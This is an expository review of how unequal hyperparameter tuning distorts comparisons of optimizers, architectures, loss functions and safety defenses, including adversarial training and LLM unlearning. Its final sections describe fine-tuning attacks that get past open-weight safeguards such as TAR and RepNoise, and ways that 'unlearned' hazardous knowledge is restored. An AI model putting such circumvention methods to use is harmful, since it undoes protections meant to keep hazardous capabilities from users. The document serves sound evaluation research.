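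The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter against the current gradient. Momentum also adds a fraction γ of the previous step. With γ = 0, momentum is identical to SGD. The best setting of momentum therefore can't be worse than the best setting of SGD, because every SGD setting is also a momentum setting. In general, if H_A is the set of update rules that optimizer A can produce, H_B is the set for optimizer B, and H_A contains H_B, then

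min L(h) over H_A ≤ min L(h) over H_B

where L(h) is the loss with settings h.

Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, includes momentum as a special case. Adam divides each step by √v_t + ε. If ε is much larger than √v_t, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and a suitably larger learning rate cancels it, leaving momentum. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never perform worse than momentum. If it does in an experiment, the researchers either didn't tune Adam enough or left the necessary settings out of the search space. Most papers left them out by keeping ε at its default of 10⁻⁸.

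Choi and colleagues tested this on a well-known 2017 result by Wilson and colleagues, who had found that Adam gave less accurate models than SGD. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they ran the original code and tuned only the initial learning rate, as in the original search. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers in the comparison reached nearly identical error rates. They also repeated the test on DeepOBS, a 2019 benchmark. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on an image task, and SGD came slightly ahead of both on a text task. When they tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam did best on both tasks, followed by momentum and then SGD.

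The default value of ε was often far from the best one, and the best values spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. In one case, a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475 reached 77.1% accuracy on a standard image benchmark, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier result with similar data processing. Some differences between optimizers remained after full tuning. On one language task, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error.

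The special-case argument applies only when tuning is unlimited, and doesn't establish how many trials are enough. With few trials, SGD may perform better because it has fewer settings to get wrong. Choi and colleagues ran 10, 50 or 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task, and noted afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But they had already run other trials to choose good search spaces, and had drawn on experience with the same models. They say that this effort "cannot easily be quantified". A paper that reported only the final 20 trials would greatly understate the effort spent on tuning.

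### Equal budgets and unfamiliar tasks

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared fifteen optimizers from the point of view of someone with a limited budget and little prior knowledge. They had not invented any of the fifteen, so they had no optimizer of their own to favor in tuning. They used eight tasks, four learning-rate schedules, and budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs, with the single run using the default settings. Including repeats with different seeds, this came to 53,760 training runs.

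No optimizer performed best on every task, and newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them, so the choice of optimizer behaved much like another hyperparameter.

Schmidt and colleagues did not tune ε for Adam, so their Adam was more limited than Choi and colleagues' version, and they acknowledge that the two could count as different optimizers. They also used similar search ranges for hyperparameters with similar names when the original papers gave no guidance. An ordinary user would probably do the same, but this can favor some methods, as Lion's weight decay shows. Sivaprasad and colleagues (2020) had also found that an optimizer's relative performance depends on the size of the tuning budget.

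Diffusion models learn to generate text, images or molecules by repairing corrupted examples. Researchers had normally trained them using AdamW, with settings taken from earlier papers. Bolatov and colleagues gave each of seven optimizers the same number of tuning trials, 100 on each of two tasks and 50 on each of two others. Each trial lasted a fifth of a full training run. They then ran full training with each optimizer's best configuration, using three seeds.

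Other optimizers clearly beat AdamW on only two of the four tasks. In modeling molecules, the gain was at most 0.3%. In modeling news text, Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 and AdamW 68.2. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) That is a substantial gap between two tuned methods, but the training runs were only 3% as long as those in the papers that introduced this type of model, and the order might change with longer training.

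The optimizers' rankings changed from task to task. Soap, for example, came second, first, fifth and fourth on four tasks. On the image task, the training objective differed by only 1.8% between the best and worst optimizers, while a standard image-quality score ranged from 6.3 to 15.3 and ranked them in a different order.

Equal numbers of trials did not make the tuning fully equal. Muon has a separate learning rate for the parameters that it doesn't treat as matrices, so its trials had to cover an extra hyperparameter. When the best value lay at the edge of the search range, Bolatov and colleagues often widened the range and searched again, but ten of the chosen values were still at an edge.

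### From optimizers to defenses

Several of these lessons apply directly to safety defenses. Two defenses with the same learning rate aren't necessarily equally well tuned. Finding the best hyperparameter value at the edge of the search range is a reason to extend the search. A ranking on one model or dataset may not hold on another. But the drop in speedup from 2x to 1.4x or less can't be used to estimate how much unequal tuning inflates claims about defenses, because a training speedup has no natural equivalent in attack success rates.

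The special-case argument also applies to safety defenses. Booster with a penalty weight of λ = 0 is ordinary safety training, so a fully tuned Booster can't do worse than ordinary safety training on the measure used for tuning, apart from random variation. If a paper uses Booster as a baseline and reports that it made a model less safe, the likely explanation is poor tuning. The argument still holds when there is an attacker if the evaluators look for the strongest attack on every candidate setting and choose the setting that does best against its strongest attack. It fails if they choose λ against one attack and then test the model with another, because λ = 0 might have done better against the second attack.

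The biggest difference from defense evaluations is that nothing in these experiments responds to the optimizer. If AdamW reaches a certain loss at a given learning rate, it will reach nearly the same loss in a repeat run, and further tuning can only reveal a better setting. An under-tuned optimizer therefore looks worse than it is, whereas an under-tuned attack makes a defense look better.

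## Architecture and loss-function comparisons repeated with matched tuning

A model's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Loss functions are closer to safety defenses than optimizers are, because a defense such as Booster is ordinary training with an extra term in the loss. Since at least 2017, researchers have repeated published comparisons of architectures and losses using the same tuning procedure for every method. They have usually found that the older methods perform much better than their published scores suggested.

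### Language models and image generators

In 2017 the standard architecture for language models was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Researchers had reported better results with newer designs. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned the LSTM and two of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, an architecture found by automatic search. A tuning program adjusted six or seven hyperparameters for each model, using the results of earlier trials to choose new values. It ran until the scores stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

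In Melis and colleagues' table, the best earlier LSTM had a perplexity of 69.0 on a standard collection of text, behind the RHN at 65.4 and a NAS model of similar size at 64.0. After tuning, the LSTM moved from last to first with 58.3, ahead of NAS at 59.7 and the RHN at 62.2. The researchers regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The new LSTMs also differed from the earlier ones in depth and some design details, so tuning may not explain the whole gain. The tuned LSTM also did best on a second collection, and the three architectures were nearly equal on a third.

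On the second collection, the LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings copied from the first and 65.9 with settings tuned on the second. The copied settings would have placed it behind the tuned RHN, which had a perplexity of 75.6 and which the tuned LSTM beat by almost ten points.

Transformers have since replaced the LSTM in most language models, so this ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers kept using the method of comparison for a while. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) proposed a modified LSTM and tuned the ordinary LSTM with the same kind of program, although the new model had two extra hyperparameters to tune.

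Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did a similar study of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. They compared seven loss functions, using the same architecture for all but one. For each loss, they tried 100 random configurations on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times with new seeds. They scored the images by FID, a statistical distance from real images, so lower is better.

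No loss won on every dataset. WGAN GP had the worst FID of the seven losses on handwritten digits (20.3, against a best of 6.7) but the best on celebrity faces (30.0, against 38.9 for the next best). A "bad" loss with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" loss with a small one. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early version. In their table, however, the WGAN loss had a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on digits but by almost 14 on faces. Matched tuning narrowed the differences between losses but did not remove them. *StudioGAN* (2022) later put 30 GANs into one software library and benchmark, and also found differences between the leading designs.

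### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same thing close together, which is useful for image search. By 2020, papers in this field often claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 losses, one of them both with and without a method for choosing training examples. For each, a search program tried 50 configurations. It scored each configuration by cross-validation, training four times with a different quarter of the training classes held out each time and averaging the scores on the held-out classes. Musgrave and colleagues then trained ten times with the best settings.

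On bird photographs, models trained with the contrastive loss returned a correct first match 68.1% of the time, more often than models trained with any newer loss. The other losses ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%. On cars and on products for sale, the best newer loss led the contrastive loss by three to four points, a real improvement but far smaller than the published ones.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss compared only one pair for every two images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images would give 16 of the 496 possible pairs. For the triplet loss, another old method, it set the margin (how much closer matching images should be than non-matching ones) to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers cited these scores instead of running the baselines themselves. A search over margins would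 have fixed the triplet setting, but tuning would not have revealed that the contrastive loss left out most of the pairs.

Some of the apparent progress came from differences in the starting network rather than from tuning. One widely cited paper started with a network that, before any metric learning, already found the right match for 48.7% of the bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the network its competitors used.

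The new comparison wasn't perfectly even either. Musgrave and colleagues tuned the settings of each loss, but trained every network with the same learning rate and a batch size of 32. The FastAP loss came last on the bird dataset, but did about as well as the others when they raised the batch size to 256.

### When the baseline improves and the proposed method doesn't

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) studied methods for classifying images with very little training data, typically 50 images per class. It compared eight specialized methods with a baseline, an ordinary network trained with the standard classification loss. On each of six datasets, every method got the same number of tuning trials, either 100 or 250. The search covered the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method, and stopped unpromising trials early.

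The baseline averaged 67.9% accuracy. Only one specialized method, Harmonic Networks, did better, with 68.7%. The next best averaged 64.9%.

Brigato and colleagues could compare their own scores with published ones for three of the methods, because the original papers had used similar data and the same type of network.

| Proposed method | Its baseline as published | The baseline retuned | Change in baseline | Change in proposed method |
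|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5% | 58.2% | +11.7 | about −0.5 |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2% | 58.2% | +6.0 | about −2 |
| Full Convolution | 26.4% | 45.0% | +18.6 | about +5 |

This asymmetry is a direct sign of unequal tuning. Let s be the best score a method can reach, and d the amount by which incomplete tuning lowered its published score. With N for the new method and B for the baseline, the published lead is

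(s_N − d_N) − (s_B − d_B) = (s_N − s_B) + (d_B − d_N)

The term s_N − s_B is the real advantage, and d_B − d_N is the part of the lead due to unequal tuning. Tuning both methods fully raises the baseline by d_B and the new method by d_N, so the lead shrinks by exactly d_B − d_N. For Deep Hybrid Networks, this difference is about 12 points, which turns a published lead of about 8 points into a deficit of 4. The lead of Harmonic Networks on this dataset falls from about 6 points to −2, and that of Full Convolution from about 5 to −8.

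A better training procedure or an easier test would tend to raise both scores, so neither would normally produce such a difference. The retuned models in the first two rows were given a slightly harder test, because Brigato and colleagues used a version without the images that also appeared in the training data. They also found that their own baseline scored about 46% with common default settings, almost the same as the published 46.5%, which suggests that the original researchers had used defaults or equally poor settings.

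The test can still mislead, because people who repeat a comparison may tune an unfamiliar method badly. Its score will then hardly move even if it was under-tuned in the original paper. Brigato and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials on a given dataset, although some methods had more settings to search than the baseline did. For one method not in the table, they couldn't work out the custom losses from the paper and left them out. A published score may also have been lucky, and it then falls when someone repeats the experiment. This makes the asymmetry larger, though such luck comes partly from extra search.

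Unequal tuning also doesn't prove that a method is useless. Harmonic Networks lost their whole published lead on the dataset in the table, but they beat the tuned baseline on four of the other five datasets. Full Convolution gained about 5 points from tuning, so its inventors had evidently under-tuned it too, though less than the baseline.

Melis and colleagues had noticed the same pattern four years earlier. Tuning improved the LSTM's perplexity by almost 11 points and the RHN's by about 3. They could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more. They called such tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

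### Fine-tuning methods and alignment losses

More recent studies have found the same problem in methods for language models. LoRA fine-tunes a large model efficiently by freezing its weights and training small added matrices. Researchers have proposed many variants as improvements. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned the original and nine variants on four kinds of task, with models of 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters. They searched over the learning rate, batch size, size of the added matrices and length of training. The methods' best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. In one set of mathematics tests, the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 points.

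The best learning rates differed much more, in one case by a factor of ten. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss. In classical theory, the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, because steps that are too large for this curvature overshoot. Three of the variants start training with much higher curvature than ordinary LoRA, so they need a lower rate.

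A comparison at one shared low learning rate therefore favors these variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on a set of mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.000001, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. A paper that used only this rate could have reported an 11-point improvement. When each method was judged at its best tested rate, ordinary LoRA scored higher than most of the variants.

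Alignment training teaches a language model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A popular method, DPO, does this with a single loss function, and researchers have proposed many other losses that they claim beat it. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives, trying at least six values of a scaling parameter, β, and four learning rates for each. After tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse.

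One difference remained. Losses that increase the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, such as DPO, generally did better than losses that raise the first and lower the second independently. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and combined two stages of training into one. Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and separated the stages, which improved both methods. The comparison therefore shows what these loss functions can achieve, which may be more than their published recipes achieve. The tests covered summaries, general instructions and mathematics, but not resistance to misuse.

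### Transformers and recurrent models

A transformer can access every earlier word directly, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. State-space models such as Mamba are modern recurrent networks that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. Earlier experiments suggested that this memory made them much worse than transformers at recalling details.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that tuning affected this conclusion. It reports more than 3,000 experiments, which used about 20,000 GPU-hours. In the main task, a model reads a list of paired symbols and must then give the partners of several of them. Two-layer transformers solved it over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window, which the grid of rates in an earlier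 study could miss entirely. With a finer grid, Mamba solved lists much longer than its memory size had seemed to allow, and the result changed from a clear win for transformers to nearly a tie.

With only one layer, the order reversed, and a well-tuned Mamba scored 99% while the transformer scored 2%. But even with tuning, Hyena, another recurrent model, still did clearly worse than two-layer transformers when its memory was small.

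Equal parameter counts did not guarantee a fair comparison either. On a text-copying task, a transformer with 150 million parameters scored 100%. A Mamba model with the same number of parameters scored 16% when it had 24 narrow layers and 100% when it had 12 wider ones.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easy they are to train. Easier training is still a practical advantage for transformers, since someone who runs only a few trials will probably miss the learning rates at which Mamba works. The finding may depend on the setup. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used a different version of the recall task and found that pure state-space models performed well across a range of learning rates. Some mixtures of state-space and transformer layers worked only in a narrow range, but the ranking stayed mostly the same for rates between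 0.0001 and 0.001.

In ordinary language modeling the effect is smaller but can still matter when models perform similarly. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, compared transformers with four recurrent designs at about 350 million parameters. In short runs with AdamW, the transformer did best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, while the recurrent designs, mixed with some transformer layers, did best at about 0.001, so they warn that using one default rate can distort a comparison. Yet for the longer runs they list 0.0003 as the default for one of these designs, Gated DeltaNet. Without any transformer layers, it finished with a loss of 2.433, just behind the transformer at 2.413. The best rate may well be lower in longer runs, but a gap this small, from single runs, doesn't show which architecture is better.

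### The person who tunes

Most researchers still choose at least some hyperparameters by hand. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much the result depends on who does the tuning. They asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier for up to 120 minutes each. Everyone had the same data, hardware and random seed, and could change the same 15 hyperparameters. The participants tried 463 configurations in total, about 15 each. Anand and colleagues then trained each person's final configuration ten times and measured its accuracy on new images.

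People with more experience got better results, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between months of experience and final accuracy. They also reached a given accuracy in fewer trials. Most of the experienced people started from the default values and built on those, while beginners more often guessed. Even among the experts, accuracy differed by as much as 5%, which is as large as many of the improvements papers report.

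The study was small and covered one model and one task. "Expert" meant more than nine months of experience, so professional researchers might differ less from each other. Some of the gap might also close with more than two hours of tuning.

Equal trial counts cannot remove this kind of inequality, because a skilled person's trials are better on average. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that an expert's trials average one standard deviation higher than a beginner's. The expert's expected best score after five trials is then about 2.2 standard deviations above the beginner's average, and the beginner would need about 40 trials to match it. If a paper reported 20 trials for each person, their tuning would appear equal.

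Automating the search helps, but a person still decides which hyperparameters to vary and over what range. People chose the coarse grid that missed Mamba's window and the fixed batch size that held back FastAP. A person also has to notice when a method fails because of a programming error. Since researchers know their own defense better than a competitor's, they will probably still tune it better even if each defense gets 20 trials.

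## Defense comparisons repeated with a better-tuned baseline

Researchers can find out how much of a defense's lead comes from a weak baseline by repeating the comparison with the same attack and better settings for the older defense. If the older defense catches up, a change of attack can't be the reason. Aerni and colleagues also strengthened the baseline in their study of privacy defenses, but they changed the attack at the same time. The best examples come from adversarial training of image classifiers and from unlearning in language models.

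### Adversarial training stopped early

In adversarial training, the program takes each batch of training images and first searches for the alteration that most increases the network's error. It starts from a small random change, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the error, and trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. After several such steps, it updates the network to reduce the error on the altered images. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that solve

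min_θ Σ_i max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where x_i is an image, y_i is its correct label, δ is the alteration and ℓ is the loss. On the CIFAR-10 images, ε is usually 8/255, so no color value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers run the same kind of search on test images to measure the robust error, the share of images that the network gets wrong under attack. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right.

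In 2019, TRADES changed the training loss to balance errors on ordinary images against errors on altered ones. Its inventors reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers considered a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked the robust error of plain adversarial training throughout a run. The error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the network kept improving on its training images.

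The published TRADES result came from a run that stopped early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it got worse too.

| Training method | Robust error at the best point | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, as rerun by Rice and colleagues | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES and plain adversarial training differ by less than one percentage point if both stop at their best point or both run to the end, but TRADES leads by more than seven points if only TRADES stops early. Rice and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the network and the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% published for TRADES.

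Rice and colleagues chose the best stopping point by looking at the test data. The TRADES figure had the same advantage, so this probably didn't affect the ranking. To measure the advantage, they held out 1,000 training images, trained a smaller network on the rest, and chose the stopping point by its error on the held-out images. The network's robust error on the test data was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test data to choose. This was a single network, but a bias of 0.2 points is much smaller than the gain of 8 points.

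Training length is a hyperparameter that takes unusually little compute to tune, because one run passes through every shorter length. The baseline could have gained its missing 8 points with no extra training, only a few more measurements. The effect was even larger on ImageNet, a bigger image collection, where further training raised a publicly released robust model's robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

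Rice and colleagues claim that early stopping matches "virtually all" the recent improvements on plain adversarial training, but their direct evidence is mostly about TRADES, and at least one other method did better than early stopping alone. On the smaller network, they tested five general remedies for overfitting. Four had robust errors between 46.3% and 48.6% at their best points, so they added little or nothing to early stopping. The fifth, which added 500,000 images labeled by another classifier, reached 40.2%.

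### When poor tuning hides an improvement

Early stopping could not be the whole explanation, since TRADES had used it too. Pang, Yang and colleagues (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2020) therefore listed the basic settings of 21 adversarial training methods from their papers and code. The number of passes through the data ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size from 32 to 256 images. Nine methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Only two methods, TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of plain adversarial training, stopped training early.

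Weight decay mattered most. Pang and colleagues trained the same network by plain adversarial training with each of the three values. Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered robust accuracy under a 10-step attack from 56.6% to 49.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed (86.1% and 85.9%), so researchers who chose the weight decay by ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one value to the other.

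The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues used different weight decay and differed in two details of how they generated altered images. Pang and colleagues found that these differences changed robust accuracy by about 5 points, as much as many published improvements. Weight decay accounted for nearly all of the gap. Changing only weight decay, from the TRADES value of 0.0002 to Rice and colleagues' 0.0005, raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.1% to 56.6%.

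Rice and colleagues' comparison was therefore also unequal, but it favored the baseline. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the better weight decay. The figures below give robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that together are stronger than the 10-step attack. Only the method and the weight decay vary.

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
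| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads the baseline by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES has the better value, but it trails by 1.3 points if only the baseline does. A reader of the 2020 debate could easily have concluded that TRADES added nothing, when poor tuning was hiding a modest advantage. However, TRADES was about 2 points less accurate on unaltered images.

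On a larger network, the retrained TRADES reached 54.4% and took first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard, ahead of a method with 53.7%. This result is weaker evidence than the table above because Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES but took its competitors' scores from released models that other teams had trained with their own settings. One close competitor, with 53.5%, used a weight decay of 0.0002 and might also have improved with a better value.

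The leaderboard ranking is six years old, but *Tuning for Two Adversaries* suggests that robustness was still sensitive to ordinary settings in 2025.

### Unlearning at matched retention

TRADES lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, but unlearning can ruin a language model entirely, because a researcher can make the model forget anything by damaging it badly enough.

The oldest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the material to be forgotten. This usually wrecks the model. A variant called gradient difference, or GradDiff, also trains normally on material the model should keep. It minimizes

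−L_forget + λ · L_retain

where the two terms are the losses on each kind of material, and the hyperparameter λ sets how much retention counts. A second variant, KL, replaces L_retain with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retained material. NPO, a newer method from 2024, uses the same penalty in the comparison below, but its push to forget weakens as the model forgets.

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) compared six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained a model on these questions and answers, then made it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measured forgetting and retention by extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 means the model can complete an answer word for word after seeing the first fifth of it. After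 unlearning, the score should be low for the targeted answers and high for the others.

When two methods differ on both scores, neither is clearly better. Wang and colleagues solved this by weakening each unlearned model until it retained about as much as the others. They averaged its parameters with those of the original model:

θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully unlearned one. They used the largest α at which the model kept roughly 90% of its original retention score (95% for a smaller model), then compared forgetting. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.83 on the retained facts and 0.77 on the targeted ones.

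| Method | Retained facts, before matching | Targeted facts, before matching | Targeted facts, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the targeted material. NPO ranks last and gradient ascent ties for first when the methods are compared only on how much the model forgets. When retention is matched, gradient ascent removes almost none of the targeted material, while NPO ties with KL.

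Wang and colleagues also tuned the methods before ranking them. They tried eight values of λ from 1 to 100 for GradDiff, KL and NPO, and also searched a second hyperparameter for NPO. On the same task, the scores for the targeted facts at λ = 1 were 0.44 for GradDiff, 0.61 for NPO and 0.69 for KL. At the selected values, they fell to 0.34, 0.11 and 0.10 respectively, reversing the order. NPO's inventors had suggested λ = 1, so this newer method needed retuning about as much as the older ones did.

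GradDiff placed third partly because of how the researchers selected λ. They used one value per method for all three tasks and both models, and chose 2 for GradDiff. With λ = 4, GradDiff would have scored 0.09 on this task, level with the other two methods. Small gaps mean little here in any case. One NPO configuration scored 0.50 in one of the paper's tables and 0.61 in another on the same task, which suggests that scores vary a lot between runs.

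On Llama-2-7B, either GradDiff or KL came first on each of the three tasks. Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers had dismissed these older methods too early. The results on Phi-1.5, the smaller model they tested, support this conclusion less strongly. NPO came first on one task and plain gradient ascent on the other two, although gradient ascent did worse than some other methods when the questions were reworded.

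One objection is that nobody proposed the averaged models, and someone who needs 90% retention might get a better result by tuning λ for that target than by averaging parameters. Wang and colleagues reply that retention changes erratically with the hyperparameters, so even intensive tuning often misses the target, while averaging changes retention smoothly. That seems right in practice, but their own match was only approximate. Retention scores on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

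### Do newer unlearning benchmarks agree?

They agree that tuning matters and find that GradDiff can do well on these scores, but they disagree about whether that makes it a good method.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and allotted 27 tuning trials to each, though its listed grid for GradDiff has only 20 combinations. It combined scores for forgetting and general usefulness, both from 0 to 1 with higher values better. GradDiff came first with 0.87, and a newer method called SimNPO came sixth with 0.49. Adding a privacy score, which measures whether the unlearned model responds to membership inference like a model that never saw the targeted facts, moved SimNPO to first place with 0.53 and GradDiff to last with 0.009.

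These were the same trained models, so tuning did not cause the reversal directly. GradDiff had forgotten too much. Its forgetting score was 0.97, while a model that had never seen the facts scored only 0.31. An attacker can notice this gap and infer that the facts were once in the training data. But the tuning probably made this worse, because Dorna and colleagues chose hyperparameters by forgetting and usefulness only, which favored settings that forget too much. They left out the privacy score because it requires a model retrained without the targeted data, which a real developer wouldn't have. A gentler setting of GradDiff might have ranked higher on all three scores together.

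Dorna and colleagues also criticize Wang and colleagues for measuring both forgetting and retention by extraction strength alone, which misses excessive forgetting and barely measures whether the model still writes fluently. Dorna and colleagues' own ranking has a different weakness, because it averages usefulness with the other scores instead of comparing methods at equal usefulness. GradDiff could therefore rank first in its first version with a usefulness of 0.79, against SimNPO's 1.00.

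In October 2026, Chew, Lu and colleagues published *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, a benchmark that tests unlearning in two models that handle both images and text. The methods had to remove knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had already learned about. Most earlier benchmarks of this kind had used the same hyperparameters for every method. Chew and colleagues show how this can mislead by comparing two methods, KL and RMU. At a shared learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL appeared to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL won by a wide margin.

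They then searched for good settings for each of nine methods. Two of the oldest and simplest, GradDiff and SCRUB, did best overall. Their version of GradDiff ranked first on one model and second on the other. SCRUB, a method from 2023, ranked fourth on the first model and first on the second. MANU, a 2025 method that had beaten GradDiff on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth and fifth. The new benchmark also used different material and tested the models on unseen images and questions, so tuning is only one possible reason for the change in order.

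This ranking also differs from a ranking by retention, since it uses the average score on retained material minus the average score on targeted material. GradDiff reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images from 72% to 48% on one model and from 87% to 57% on the other. Someone who needed those abilities might well prefer a method that forgets less.

Even a study designed to tune every method can leave some of them under-tuned. Eight of the nine methods had a learning rate to tune, and Chew and colleagues tried four values for each. On both models, the best value for six of the eight was at the edge of the range. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest rate they tried for KL was 0.00002. At that rate, KL hardly changed the model (its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about targeted images stayed at 88.8%), and it ranked seventh. On the other model, they tried rates up to 0.00005,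 which worked best, and KL ranked third. KL might also have worked on Qwen3-VL-8B at a higher rate.

New papers that propose unlearning methods still differ in how they tune the methods they compare. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes every method separately on each benchmark, whereas *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tunes its baselines on one topic and reuses those settings for the whole dataset.

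### What a fixed attack can miss

A better baseline corrects the relative claim only for the attack or test in use, and a weak test can still mislead.

Pang and colleagues tested a proposed change to adversarial training that ends the search for harmful alterations early, so that the network trains on easier images. On a small network, this raised ordinary accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy under the 10-step attack fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. More tuning of the baseline would not have revealed this loss of robustness, because it hardly showed up under the 10-step attack.

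Unlearning tests have the same problem. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes earlier findings that harmless further training, or storing the model's parameters at lower precision, can restore supposedly removed knowledge. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which rewording the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models up to tenfold.

Wang and colleagues partly accounted for this when they chose extraction strength as their measure. They attacked unlearned models in four ways, including retraining on the forgotten facts, and found that extraction strength before an attack generally predicted extraction strength afterwards better than the other measures did. This makes their ranking more credible, but a high correlation only means that the models keep roughly the same order. It would be just as high if an attack restored much of the targeted knowledge in all of them.

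## Defense evaluations repeated with a better-tuned attack

Researchers can check whether an evaluation used a weak attack by keeping the published defense and putting more effort into the attack. Tuning the baselines better won't reveal the problem if every defense in the comparison faced a weak attack. Safeguards for open-weight models suit this test because their developers often release the defended model. Anyone can then attack the same model the original paper tested, so a different result can't be due to a badly rebuilt defense.

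### The same attacks with new seeds

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model until its internal activations on harmful questions look like random noise. TAR first removes hazardous knowledge in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that the knowledge is hard to restore. The RepNoise and TAR papers considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, and the re-tests used only that kind of attack.

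The test of TAR used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The model scored about 71% without TAR and close to 25% with it. An attack succeeds if it brings the score back up.

Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the TAR paper five times each, using the original code and settings but a new random order of the training data each time. The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new results, but the best of the five runs for each attack reached more than 60%. With 1,273 questions, chance would normally move a score of 25% by only one or two points, so these runs restored much of the lost knowledge.

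The RepNoise code used the data in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures with that fixed order, then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

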